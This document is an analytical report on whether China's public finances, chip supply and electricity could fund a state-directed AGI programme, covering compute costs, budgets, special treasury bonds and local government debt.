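# China's fiscal and hardware capacity to fund a state-directed AGI effort

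## What a state-directed AGI effort would have to pay for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several American companies and some Chinese ones, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are trying to build it. They fund the work mostly from revenue, investment and debt. In a state-directed AGI effort, the Chinese state would set the goal and supply or steer most of the money and computing power. China has announced no such programme. Whether it could afford and equip one depends on public finance, chip supply and electricity.

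The cost of a state-directed AGI effort depends on what the state means by AGI. Luong (2026) compares two meanings in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 the Commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed people in all cognitive domains. Chinese officials write 通用人工智能, which translators render as either "AGI" or "general AI". Luong takes it to mean broadly capable systems, wanted for purposes such as higher factory productivity, with no claim that they match the human mind. A government that wants useful industrial models can stop well short of the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, while one that wants AGI in the Commission's sense has to reach the frontier and keep paying as it advances.

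### Compute and how to count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train it by feeding in data and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Training a model and running it both require processing capacity, which the industry calls compute. A single answer takes little compute, but serving millions of users takes a great deal, as does running AI agents that work on one task for hours. Most compute comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line.

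Analysts convert different AI chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the rated throughput of a single Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022, which is about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. The Chinese government counts in EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations a second, so one EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. In Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026), a vice minister of industry put the country's AI computing at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, which would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. This conversion is rough because Xinhua didn't state the precision, and a chip's rating rises as precision falls. The unit also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic rating, though its larger and faster memory lets it do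 more work.

Luong lists two models from 2025, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 training operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. If chips deliver 40 per cent of their rated speed, a reasonable figure for a large run, and training lasts 100 days, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 useful operations. Grok 4 would then have needed around 145,000 H100s and Qwen3-Max around 4,300.

On paper, China's national computing capacity is about fifteen times the larger number. But a training run needs closely connected chips, and the national total counts machines spread across many provinces and owners. A programme also requires more than one training run. A laboratory spends heavily on experiments that never become products, and it has to serve its users in the meantime.

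### The bill

Accelerators are the largest item. Their price includes high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside the processor to feed it data fast enough. The networking that lets thousands of chips work as one machine comes next. Luong notes that long runs on thousands of GPUs inevitably bring hardware failures, so developers also pay for enough redundancy that one fault does not waste millions of dollars of training. The remaining physical costs are buildings, cooling, substations, and power lines.

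Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. These are a seller's rough figures for American equipment, and Chinese costs would differ. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April that Chinese foundries have to make advanced chips on older machines, which lowers the share of chips that work and raises the cost of each. Chan also said that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which lowers power efficiency. A Chinese builder would therefore probably need more chips, networking and electricity for each H100-equivalent, even if land and construction cost less.

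Electricity matters more as a physical limit than as an expense. Drawing one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs 3.5 billion yuan, or about 1 per cent of the cost of building Huang's data centre. The chips are the recurring expense, because a programme must replace them every few years to stay at the frontier.

The effort would also have to pay for staff and data. According to Chan, Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reached as much as half in 2022, so there is plenty of talent, though not all of it works in China. Luong describes American laboratories buying labelled data from outside suppliers and converting microfilm and physical archives into training text. A state could provide records that no company can buy, which would save some money but would not reduce the number of chips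 needed.

The Chinese government's deficit target implies a 2026 gross domestic product of about 147 trillion yuan, or $21.6 trillion at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. One per cent of GDP is therefore about 1.47 trillion yuan, or $216 billion. Huang's gigawatt data centre would cost 340 billion to 410 billion yuan, around a quarter of one per cent of GDP. The reported 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan equals 1.4 per cent of one year's GDP.

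### Three ways to organise it

The state could found a new laboratory and pay for everything. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a precedent. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, recounts its history. The Beijing city government set up the institute in 2020 with backing from the science and education ministries and in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is basic research on "general intelligent agents".

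Expanding such an institute to frontier scale would put every cost, including salaries, on the public budget. It would also go against the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's main planning document for 2026 to 2030, which gives companies a larger role in research. In *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University traces this to an old worry that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and institutes with weak links to the market.

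A second option is to lend state computing to companies that already build strong models. The state would pay for chips, buildings and power, while the companies kept their own researchers, code and data. The plan lays much of the legal and administrative groundwork by endorsing government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, national scheduling of capacity, and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes the scheduling scheme as a way to route work to underused data centres. That makes better use of existing hardware but does not produce one very large machine. If the state did build one, officials would have to choose between giving it to a single company and dividing it among rivals.

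The cheapest option for the treasury is to let companies spend their own money and influence what they spend it on. Charles Sun of Yale, also in the forum, lists the means already in use or proposed: a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, cheap power for data centres with Chinese chips, and further local incentives. Luong names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as places that have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Such subsidies can tip the choice between two chips, but power costs so little compared with hardware that they would not finance a frontier cluster. Total spending would be limited to what the companies can invest, such as the $53 billion or more that Alibaba plans to put into AI over three years. The state also has the least control under this arrangement because, in Sun's account, it makes cooperation cheaper for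 firms rather than ordering them to build specific models.

Real programmes could combine these. Johnson describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards for evaluating models, while Alibaba, ByteDance and other firms are expected to apply breakthroughs at scale.

### The dispute over intent

Johnson believes that a Chinese AGI effort is in effect under way, and rejects the common contrast between an American race to AGI and a Chinese focus on practical applications. Johnson thinks the Party wants both and sees each as helping the other: wide use of AI brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research could produce a general intelligence that the Party controls. Johnson bases this on a series of documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan included research on general AI theory. In 2023, Beijing's city government proposed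 "exploring new paths toward AGI" and pooling computing from several clouds. Shanghai followed with its own AGI programme in April 2025, the month in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The local documents are stronger evidence than the national ones because they explicitly mention AGI. Johnson acknowledges that Xi never used the term in his 2018 speech on AI, which the essay treats as a blueprint for AGI. The "AI+" policy concerns the spread of AI agents and models through the economy, and Johnson interprets it as having "effectively designated applied AGI" a national benchmark.

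Chan told Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. In Chan's view, officials and most of the industry care about efficient models, wide adoption and robotics. The one Chinese effort Chan considers comparable to the Manhattan Project is the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, in which Huawei coordinates a network of foundries and equipment makers. That drive matters for China's capacity to pursue AGI because success would remove the main physical obstacle to an AGI programme, even if the chips were made for other purposes.

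Chan also attributes the Chinese approach partly to shortages of computing power and capital. Luong leaves open whether it reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". If necessity explains much of it, current policy is a poor guide to what Beijing would do if it had several times as many chips.

Both sides can find support in the Five-Year Plan, which encourages work on AI agents, robotics and related fields, and then adds that China should "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's longer chronology. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the mention fills less than half a sentence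 in 140 pages. It comes with no funding figure, lead agency or deadline. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, observes that the government's work report for 2026 omits AGI, and infers that officials regard it as a long-term interest rather than an urgent task for this year.

Opinion has shifted somewhat since then, mainly because of the companies. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists in September and found them less certain that China was uninterested in AGI. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment still thought the leadership valued AI as an aid to a huge number of industries. Thompson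 also quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge through robots and contact with the physical world. A programme built on that expectation would need factories, machines and people to collect data, none of which would be included in a count of H100-equivalents.

Official language has changed too. In July, Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on a speech by Xi, presented AI as an engine of growth that must stay safe and controllable. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on what both governments would now call "super intelligence". In mid-November, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*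 (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but the article did not call for slowing down. A follow-up on the journal's website on 27 November, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Qiushi, 2026), covered international cooperation and keeping AI under human control.

These statements show that senior officials now discuss very powerful AI as a real prospect, but none includes a commitment to fund it. By early December 2026, Beijing had announced no AGI programme with its own budget. A secret programme is conceivable, but at the scale of 145,000 H100s, its chip orders and grid connections would be hard to hide.

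## Central government borrowing and special treasury bonds

Every March, China's finance ministry submits four budgets to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. CSIS, a Washington research group, describes how they fit together in a feature on the 2025 budget. The main one, the general public budget, takes in most taxes and pays for schools, defence, research and ordinary administration. The government funds budget takes in land-sale revenue and the proceeds of certain bonds, and spends mostly on construction. The state capital operations budget collects part of the profits of state companies, and the social insurance fund budget pays pensions and medical bills. An AGI programme could draw research money from the general public budget, but the special bonds that finance large construction projects are in the government funds budget.

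The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) sets general public spending for 2026 at 30.01 trillion yuan and the deficit at 5.89 trillion, about 4 per cent of GDP. Local governments do roughly 85 per cent of this spending. The central government expects to collect 9.57 trillion yuan and pay out 15 trillion. Of that 15 trillion, 10.4 trillion goes to local governments and 4.54 trillion to the central government's own spending, including 1.91 trillion for defence, 874 billion for interest and 426 billion for science and technology.

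### What the headline deficit leaves out

The 5.89 trillion yuan deficit covers only the general public budget, and the ministry calculates it after adding 2.05 trillion yuan of reserves, leftover money and transfers from other budgets to revenue. Special bonds appear in the government funds budget. For 2026 the ministry plans 4.4 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds, which local governments issue mainly for investment projects, and 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds, which the central government issues for terms of 20 years or more. Another 300 billion yuan of special treasury bonds will add to the capital of large state banks. The government funds budget balances only because the ministry counts this 6 trillion yuan of borrowing towards total revenue.

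Estimates of the full deficit differ because analysts add different items to the official deficit. Caixin's *China's 2026 Budget Signals a Historic Shift in Offloading Local Debt* (2026) adds the special bonds, which gives 11.89 trillion yuan of new debt, or 8.1 per cent of GDP. Sinolytics, a consultancy, puts the broad deficit at 9.2 per cent without showing its working. Taking planned spending in every budget except social insurance and subtracting those budgets' revenue, excluding borrowing, gives the same figure, or 13.5 trillion yuan. CSIS used this method for 2025 and got 9.61 per cent. The 1.6 trillion yuan difference between the two 2026 estimates is mostly money that governments saved in earlier years, so spending it widens the deficit without creating new debt.

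The International Monetary Fund's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) gives the highest estimate, a projected deficit of 14.2 per cent of GDP for 2026, because it also counts state investment funds and the companies that borrow on behalf of local governments.

Ultra-long bonds count as central government debt. The legislature raised the ceiling on that debt from 41.86 trillion yuan to 48.55 trillion for 2026, and the increase equals the central deficit of 5.09 trillion plus the two kinds of special treasury bond. If Beijing paid for an AGI programme with ultra-long bonds, the headline deficit would stay at 4 per cent while the debt grew.

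### From the legislature to the building site

The State Council, China's cabinet, proposes the year's quota of ultra-long bonds, and the legislature votes on it with the rest of the budget. In 2026 it voted on 12 March (Xinhua, *Report on China's central and local budgets*, 2026). The finance ministry then auctions the bonds in instalments. It began issuing them in 2024, when the total was 1 trillion yuan, and they can run for 20, 30 or 50 years (Chen, *China's Special Treasury Bond Issuance to Drop to USD232 Billion This Year*, 2026). The first auction of 2026, on 24 April, offered 34 billion yuan of 20-year bonds and 85 billion yuan of 30-year bonds.

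The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, chooses the projects for the largest part of the money. It starts before the auctions, and even before the vote. *China Issues Second Batch of Key Projects for 2026* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the NDRC released its first list in late December and a supplementary one in late February. The April list brought the total to 606.5 billion yuan, 76 per cent of the year's money for such projects, before the finance ministry had sold any of the 2026 bonds. The last list, in July, brought it to 800 billion yuan for 1,417 projects (*China finalizes 2026 list of key national projects*, China Daily, 2026). Officials can evidently commit money quickly once they have agreed on a project.

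Of the 1.3 trillion yuan raised in 2025, the central government spent 231 billion itself and transferred 1,069 billion to local governments. For many projects, the bond money is only part of the financing. Zhu describes it as low-cost capital that should attract other investors, and the NDRC's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) mentions a new arrangement for adding very long loans. In June 2026, the national auditor told legislators that some recipients had misappropriated or misused ultra-long bond money, according to GMT8 Press' *2025 annual audit report released* (2026).

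The average project on the 2026 lists received about 565 million yuan. At the prices Jensen Huang gave investors, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost six or seven hundred times that. The NDRC could put one on its list, but a project of that size would probably need a decision from the top leadership first.

### How much has reached computing and chips

The finance ministry and the NDRC divide the ultra-long bond money as follows, in billions of yuan:

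| Use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major national strategies and security capacity in key areas | 800 | 800 |
| Equipment upgrades | 200 | 200 |
| Trade-in subsidies for consumers | 300 | 250 |
| No use named in the budget report | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,300 |

Computing would fit best under national strategies and security capacity, which includes self-reliance in science and technology. Few of the examples that officials published for 2025 involve computing. In the Chinese text of its report, the NDRC (2026) lists research facilities at national laboratories, including a materials centre and a test site for brain-computer interfaces. It also lists high-speed rail along the Yangtze, an airport expansion in Shanghai, about 5 million hectares of improved farmland, city pipes, 134 secondary schools, hospital wards and university campuses, but no computing centre or chip factory.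 Some smaller computing projects may have been among the 1,459 funded that year, but the NDRC would probably have mentioned a very large one.

In April 2026, the NDRC named AI infrastructure, which press reports put first among the fields on that month's list, but it gave no amount. The list's 336 projects shared 216.8 billion yuan and also included pipes, farmland, transport and universities. If AI infrastructure received a quarter of the money, which is a generous guess, it got about 54 billion yuan, roughly a seventh of the cost of Huang's data centre. China Daily's summary of the full-year programme mentions scientific and technological innovation but not AI.

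Equipment grants are a possible but minor source of funding. Chen reports that they supported about 8,400 projects in 2025, which works out at an average of 24 million yuan each. That could help a factory buy servers, but it would cover little of the cost of a frontier cluster.

Central money outside the special bonds could also reach computing. The 2026 budget includes 755 billion yuan for ordinary central investment, and Caixin reports 800 billion yuan of separate policy financing for fields that include AI. The defence budget is harder to assess because the finance ministry publishes only a single total. CSIS cites unofficial estimates that China's real military spending is 30 to 40 per cent above the official figure. On the 2025 budget, that would be an extra 530 billion to 710 billion yuan, and how much of it goes to AI is not public.

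### The science budget

Press accounts of the 2026 science budget give different growth rates. The 10 per cent figure is for central government spending on science and technology, which rises from 387.7 billion yuan in 2025 to 426.4 billion. *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026) calls this China's "fiscal expenditure" on science, which could be mistaken for the national total. Central and local governments together spent much more, averaging nearly 1.1 trillion yuan a year from 2021 to 2025 (5.4 trillion in total).

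Other accounts give a rise of about 7 per cent. Sinolytics doesn't name a budget line for its figure, and the nearest official figure is the same central line's 7.1 per cent growth in 2025. The 7 per cent can't be an official target for combined central and local science spending, because the finance ministry doesn't publish one, as MERICS (2026), a Berlin institute that studies China, points out. Actual spending by all levels of government was 8 per cent higher in January and February 2026 than a year earlier.

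Even the faster growth adds only 39 billion yuan. The entire central science budget would pay for about one gigawatt of data centre capacity at Huang's prices. That budget already supports national laboratories, major research programmes and a 16.3 per cent increase in basic research.

### How much more Beijing could borrow

At the end of 2025 the central government owed 41.2 trillion yuan, about 29 per cent of GDP, and local governments officially owed another 54.8 trillion. BOFIT's *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, puts their combined debt at 69 per cent of GDP. A central government with so little debt of its own would normally have plenty of room to borrow.

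Borrowing is also cheap. According to the IMF, the yield on ten-year government bonds was 1.8 per cent in 2025, down from 3.1 per cent in 2021. The economy grew by 3.9 per cent in current prices, faster than interest was adding to the debt. Longer loans cost more. The Standard's *China to keep ultra long special bond tenors* reports that, as the ministry prepared the 2026 sales, the gap between 30-year and one-year yields reached 1.16 percentage points, the widest since August 2023.

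Beijing could sell more bonds without relying on foreign lenders, because China saves more than it invests at home. The IMF estimates that it saved 42.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 and invested 38.8 per cent domestically. The remaining 3.3 per cent, its current-account surplus, added to its claims on other countries. Beijing would also have enough dollars for imported chips, since the NDRC reports foreign-exchange reserves of $3.36 trillion. The low yields hurt savers, however. Continuum Economics' *China* attributes them partly to financial suppression, meaning policies that steer savings into government debt and other low-return assets.

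Weak demand strengthens the case for borrowing now. The GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, fell by 1 per cent in 2025, and the IMF expects it to fall a further 0.7 per cent in 2026, so extra public spending is unlikely to cause much inflation. The IMF wants fiscal policy to stay expansionary until deflation has clearly ended, but with more money for households and the property sector and less for inefficient investment and industrial policy. A huge data-centre programme would do nearly the opposite. It would also do little for domestic demand if the data centres used foreign chips.

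MERICS is more pessimistic about the same accounts. It calculates that the deficit has grown by an average of 14 per cent a year since 2019, and doubts that Beijing can keep raising spending. Interest made up almost a fifth of the central government's own spending in 2025, between the shares CSIS gives for the United States (13.2 per cent) and Japan (24.4 per cent) that year. This is a burden but hardly a crisis. The trend is more worrying, as interest payments by central and local governments together were 22 per cent higher in the first two months of 2026 than a year before.

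Revenue is weak as well. General public revenue fell by 1.7 per cent in 2025, and the finance ministry expects it to grow by only 2.2 per cent in 2026, while the IMF projects that GDP will grow by 3.8 per cent in current prices. Deflation holds revenue down because the state collects taxes on current prices. The IMF also expects real growth to slow from 4.5 per cent in 2026 to 3.4 per cent in 2030.

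Pensions will take more of this money as the population ages. The central government will transfer 1.25 trillion yuan to basic pension schemes in 2026. The social insurance budget as a whole has a surplus of 1.27 trillion yuan, but without 3.11 trillion yuan in government subsidies it would have a deficit of 1.84 trillion yuan.

Local governments also depend on Beijing for annual transfers and for help with their debts. If the central government eventually had to take over what local financing companies owe, its 29 per cent debt ratio would understate its obligations. The IMF's widest measure of government debt, which includes those companies' debts, was 127 per cent of GDP in 2025, and the IMF projects that it will reach 154 per cent in 2030. The IMF wants the central government to spend 5 per cent of GDP, or more than 7 trillion yuan, on protecting people who paid for homes that developers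 never finished.

These claims are politically hard to refuse and total trillions of yuan a year. They are a strong argument against a permanent programme costing several per cent of GDP, but a much weaker argument against one costing a few hundred billion yuan.

### A programme of 400 billion yuan a year

Suppose Beijing spent 400 billion yuan a year, near the top of Huang's range for one gigawatt. Over five years this would come to 2 trillion yuan, the same amount as the reported data-centre plan. How large it looks depends on the comparison:

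| Compared with | 2026 amount (trillion yuan) | 400 billion yuan as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| GDP | 147 | 0.27% |
| General public budget spending | 30.01 | 1.3% |
| The central government's own spending | 4.54 | 8.8% |
| Ultra-long special treasury bonds | 1.3 | 31% |
| Bonds for national strategies and security capacity | 0.8 | 50% |
| Central science and technology spending | 0.426 | 94% |

Share of GDP best indicates whether the country can afford the programme. The lower rows matter if Beijing wants to fund it from existing budgets. Taking 400 billion yuan from the bonds for national strategies would halve the money for railways, pipes, farmland and universities, and local governments would bear most of the cut.

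Raising the quota from 1.3 trillion to 1.7 trillion yuan would be easier. It would add 0.27 per cent of GDP to central debt each year and at first take no money from other projects. The quota already rose by 300 billion yuan between 2024 and 2025, and Beijing authorised an extra 1 trillion yuan of bonds partway through 2023. Central debt also ended 2025 about 630 billion yuan below its legal ceiling, though new spending would still need approval.

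At an assumed interest rate of 2.5 per cent, borrowing the first 400 billion yuan would cost 10 billion a year in interest. After five years, interest on the full 2 trillion would be 50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of the central government's 2026 interest bill. Beijing could avoid the extra debt by cutting support for other industries. Newswav's *IMF urges China to pivot towards consumer-led expansion* reports an IMF estimate that such support cost about 4 per cent of GDP in 2023. If the share is still similar, the programme would need about a fifteenth of that money.

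A programme costing 1 per cent of GDP would be much harder to fund. At 1.47 trillion yuan a year, it would exceed either the ultra-long bond quota or the central transfer for pensions. Financing it with new debt would raise planned central borrowing for 2026 by 22 per cent. Beijing could probably still sell the bonds, but it would have to do so every year while interest and pension costs rose.

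## Local government debt and local subsidies for computing

Provinces, cities and counties would probably do much of the spending on any large national programme. From January to October 2026 they spent 19.14 trillion yuan (84 per cent of general public spending) but collected only 10.76 trillion (55 per cent of the revenue), according to finance ministry figures in 千龙网's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026). Central transfers cover most of the difference, and bonds and savings cover the rest.

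The imbalance dates from a 1994 tax reform, which gave Beijing a larger share of the main taxes and left most public services to localities. MERICS notes that the central government funds most defence and foreign affairs spending, while localities contribute far more than it does to schools, health care, social security, science and support for industry.

### How land sales filled the gap

The state owns urban land in China, and local governments sell developers the right to use it for decades. Typically a city took over farmland, compensated the farmers, put in roads and pipes, and sold the land-use rights for much more than it had spent. The IMF estimates that land sales left local governments with about 2.5 trillion yuan after those costs in 2020, or 2.4 per cent of GDP, and 1 trillion yuan in 2025, or 0.7 per cent. The difference of 1.5 trillion yuan a year would pay for about four one-gigawatt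 data centres at the prices Jensen Huang has given.

The property slump caused the fall, because developers who can't sell homes don't buy land. The slump has continued, and land-sale revenue before costs dropped another 25.8 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, to 1.85 trillion yuan. Property taxes are shrinking too, with falls of 14.9 per cent in the tax on property purchases and 16.6 per cent in the tax on gains in land value (央广网, *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*, 2026).

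China's general public revenue has risen by 4.9 per cent, compared with the 2.2 per cent the finance ministry forecast in March, helped by higher industrial prices and a busy stock market. Most of the improvement went to the central government, whose revenue grew by 7.5 per cent while local revenue grew by 2.9 per cent. Science and technology spending by all levels of government had risen by 8 per cent in January and February, but was up only 0.5 per cent by the end of October. Since the central government planned a 10 per cent increase in its own science budget, local governments have probably cut theirs, although central ministries may be spending late in the year.

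The poorest levels of government have the least fiscal room. The *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026) from AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, finds that low revenue, compulsory social spending, off-budget debts and stricter borrowing controls have made many localities cautious, especially at the lower tiers.

### Financing vehicles and the debt swap

Until 2015, Chinese law did not authorize local governments to issue debt, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Local Government Bond Issuance Breaks CNY10 Trillion for First Time*, and the finance ministry sold only small amounts of bonds on their behalf. Local governments instead borrowed through companies they set up, called local government financing vehicles (LGFVs). They gave the LGFVs money, land or shares, and the LGFVs took out loans and sold bonds to build roads, housing and industrial parks. Many of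 these projects earned little, but lenders expected the government to help if an LGFV couldn't pay.

The finance ministry recognises some of this borrowing as "hidden debt", meaning off-budget debt that a local government explicitly backs. In November 2024 Beijing announced a programme to move this debt onto the official books. Fortune (2024) reported that the legislature would raise the limit on local debt by 6 trillion yuan over three years for this purpose. Another 4 trillion yuan comes from existing bond quotas, at 800 billion a year for five years.

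Suppose a local government financing vehicle owes a bank 100 million yuan at an assumed 5 per cent interest. The provincial government sells a bond and passes the money down, and the vehicle repays the bank. The government now owes bondholders the same 100 million yuan, so the total debt is unchanged, though it is easier to see. Local government bonds carried an average rate of 2.86 per cent in September 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Most of China’s Local Bond Funds Go to Debt Repayment*. At that rate, annual interest falls from 5 million yuan to 2.86 million, and the principal falls due years later.

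Local governments' officially reported hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025 (Caixin Global, *China Slashes Hidden Local Government Debt by Half in Two Years*, 2026). Their official debt grew by 7.29 trillion yuan, or 15 per cent, in 2025 (Chen, *China's Local Gov't Debt Remains Controllable Despite Growing 15% in 2025*, 2026). About 2.8 trillion of that increase came from swapping hidden debt for official debt.

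Local governments sold almost 10.4 trillion yuan of bonds in the first eleven months of 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Local Gov't Bond Sales Top Last Year's Total* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of this went to repaying existing debt, which left less than 4.2 trillion yuan for all new projects.

Beijing is also stopping local governments from borrowing through financing vehicles. The number of these vehicles fell by 92 per cent between March 2023 and September 2026, according to a State Council report described in *China's Pace of Shutting Down Local Gov’t Financing Vehicles Speeds Up* (Chen, 2026). To leave the official list, a vehicle has to clear its hidden debt, get its main creditors' agreement and stop raising money for the government, but it doesn't have to become profitable. *China’s LGFVs Face Test of Survival After Debt Cleanup* (Cheng, 2026) finds that the companies'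 ability to run a business lags well behind their progress in leaving the list. Yuan Haixia of the rating agency China Chengxin estimates that banks have cut the vehicles' credit lines by about 40 trillion yuan from 160 trillion in 2024.

Officials who try again to borrow off the books risk punishment. In September 2026 the Party's discipline commission and the finance ministry publicised six cases in which they had held officials accountable for hidden debt (Cheng (2026), in *China Names and Shames Local Officials Over Hidden Debt Violations*).

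### How much localities owe

The estimates range from about 60 trillion yuan to more than twice that:

| Measure | Date | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Official local government debt | End of 2025 | 54.8 | 39% |
| Official local government debt | October 2026 | 61 | 41% |
| Official hidden debt | End of 2025 | 6.5 | 5% |
| IMF estimate of LGFV debt | End of 2025 | 71.4 | 51% |
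| Official local debt plus the IMF's LGFV estimate | End of 2025 | 126.2 | 90% |

The finance ministry counts a local government financing vehicle's debt only if a local government explicitly backs it. The IMF treats the vehicles as part of the government, because they do the government's work and many can't support themselves, and counts all the interest-bearing debt of those that have issued listed bonds. At the end of 2023, the IMF's figure was about four and a half times official hidden debt. The ratio had risen to eleven by the end of 2025, because hidden debt fell while the vehicles' total borrowing rose by 7 trillion yuan.

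Chinese officials told the IMF that the operating debt of local government financing vehicles belongs in stress tests and not in government debt. That is reasonable for companies with paying customers, such as water utilities, which can service their own loans. But the IMF finds that many vehicles don't earn enough to cover even their operating costs, so the government's exposure must be well above the official debt figure.

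Independent estimates depend on how much operating debt the analyst thinks a government would have to rescue. CFi.CN's *地方化债近忧远虑并存* (2026) summarises a broker's note that puts official hidden debt below 3.4 trillion yuan in October 2026. The note estimates that vehicles closely tied to governments owed another 4.1 trillion in unrecognised operating debt by mid-2026, up from 3.2 trillion at the end of 2025, which is still a small fraction of the IMF's total. Other analysts doubt the official progress. The Atlantic Council's *Beijing extends and pretends* cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that vehicles had restructured debt equal to only a quarter of the hidden total, though the swap has continued since then.

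*Here is why China's debt level won't limit macro policy space* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, puts total government debt on the IMF's broader measure at about 107 per cent of GDP for 2026, but the IMF's main projection is 135 per cent. The lower number matches a secondary line in the IMF's tables, which counts only about two-thirds of the debt of local government financing vehicles (LGFVs) and leaves out state investment funds.

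The official figure is the debt local governments must repay by law, while the IMF's is a guide to how large a rescue could become. Each percentage point of interest on 71.4 trillion yuan costs 714 billion yuan a year, more than enough to build one of Huang's data centres.

### How a locality supports computing

Special-purpose bonds are the largest local source of money for construction. A locality is supposed to repay them from the income of the project they finance, and a data centre that rents out computing power can in principle qualify. In December 2024 the State Council added computing equipment to the fields in which localities may use bond money as a project's equity, which lets the project support larger bank loans. The 2026 quota of 4.4 trillion yuan could pay for about ten one-gigawatt data centres, but it also has to cover roads, housing and old debts. In 2025 localities put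 more than 500 billion yuan of bond money into land reserves and about 80 billion into government investment funds that back young technology companies. It was the first time they had used the bonds for such funds.

Cheap land makes little financial difference to either the locality or the builder. A one-gigawatt site might occupy a square kilometre. At an assumed 1,000 yuan per square metre, the land is worth 1 billion yuan, or about 0.25% of the cost of the data centre. Giving it away may help a county compete with its neighbours for a project, but it leaves the bill for chips almost unchanged.

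Electricity discounts are worth more over time. Discounts of up to half in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia could save a one-gigawatt data centre about 1.75 billion yuan a year, assuming a price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour before the discount. The local budget, the power companies or other customers have to bear that cost.

Computing vouchers are credits that companies spend on rented computing power, and Shenzhen's scheme is among the larger ones. In December 2024 the city government announced up to 500 million yuan a year in "training vouchers". A company renting computing power to train large models can claim up to half the contract price, capped at 10 million yuan. Start-ups can claim up to 60 per cent.

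At the 50 per cent rate, Shenzhen's budget supports 1 billion yuan of rentals a year. At an assumed price of 15 yuan an hour each, that pays for about 7,600 H100-equivalents running all year. In that year, they could complete six training runs the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, or a fifth of one the size of Grok 4. No single company could do either with its voucher alone, because the ceiling limits the subsidised contract to 20 million yuan, or about 150 H100-equivalents for a year. The scheme suits start-ups and firms adapting existing models, but it is too small to make much difference to a frontier laboratory.

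Vouchers are less likely than construction grants to fund a data centre that stands idle, because the city pays only when a company is willing to pay part of the price of the computing power itself.

A locality can also take a stake in a data-centre company, paying with cash, land or a finished building. The company can then borrow against those assets, and the locality shares any profit. Localities created the financing vehicles in the same way, and the risk is the same. Wen Laicheng of the Central University of Finance and Economics told Chen that, once the vehicles are gone, China will still have to stop localities from raising money illegally through ordinary state companies. Researchers are urging former vehicles to find businesses with a steady cash flow, which a data centre appears to offer as long as its tenants pay.

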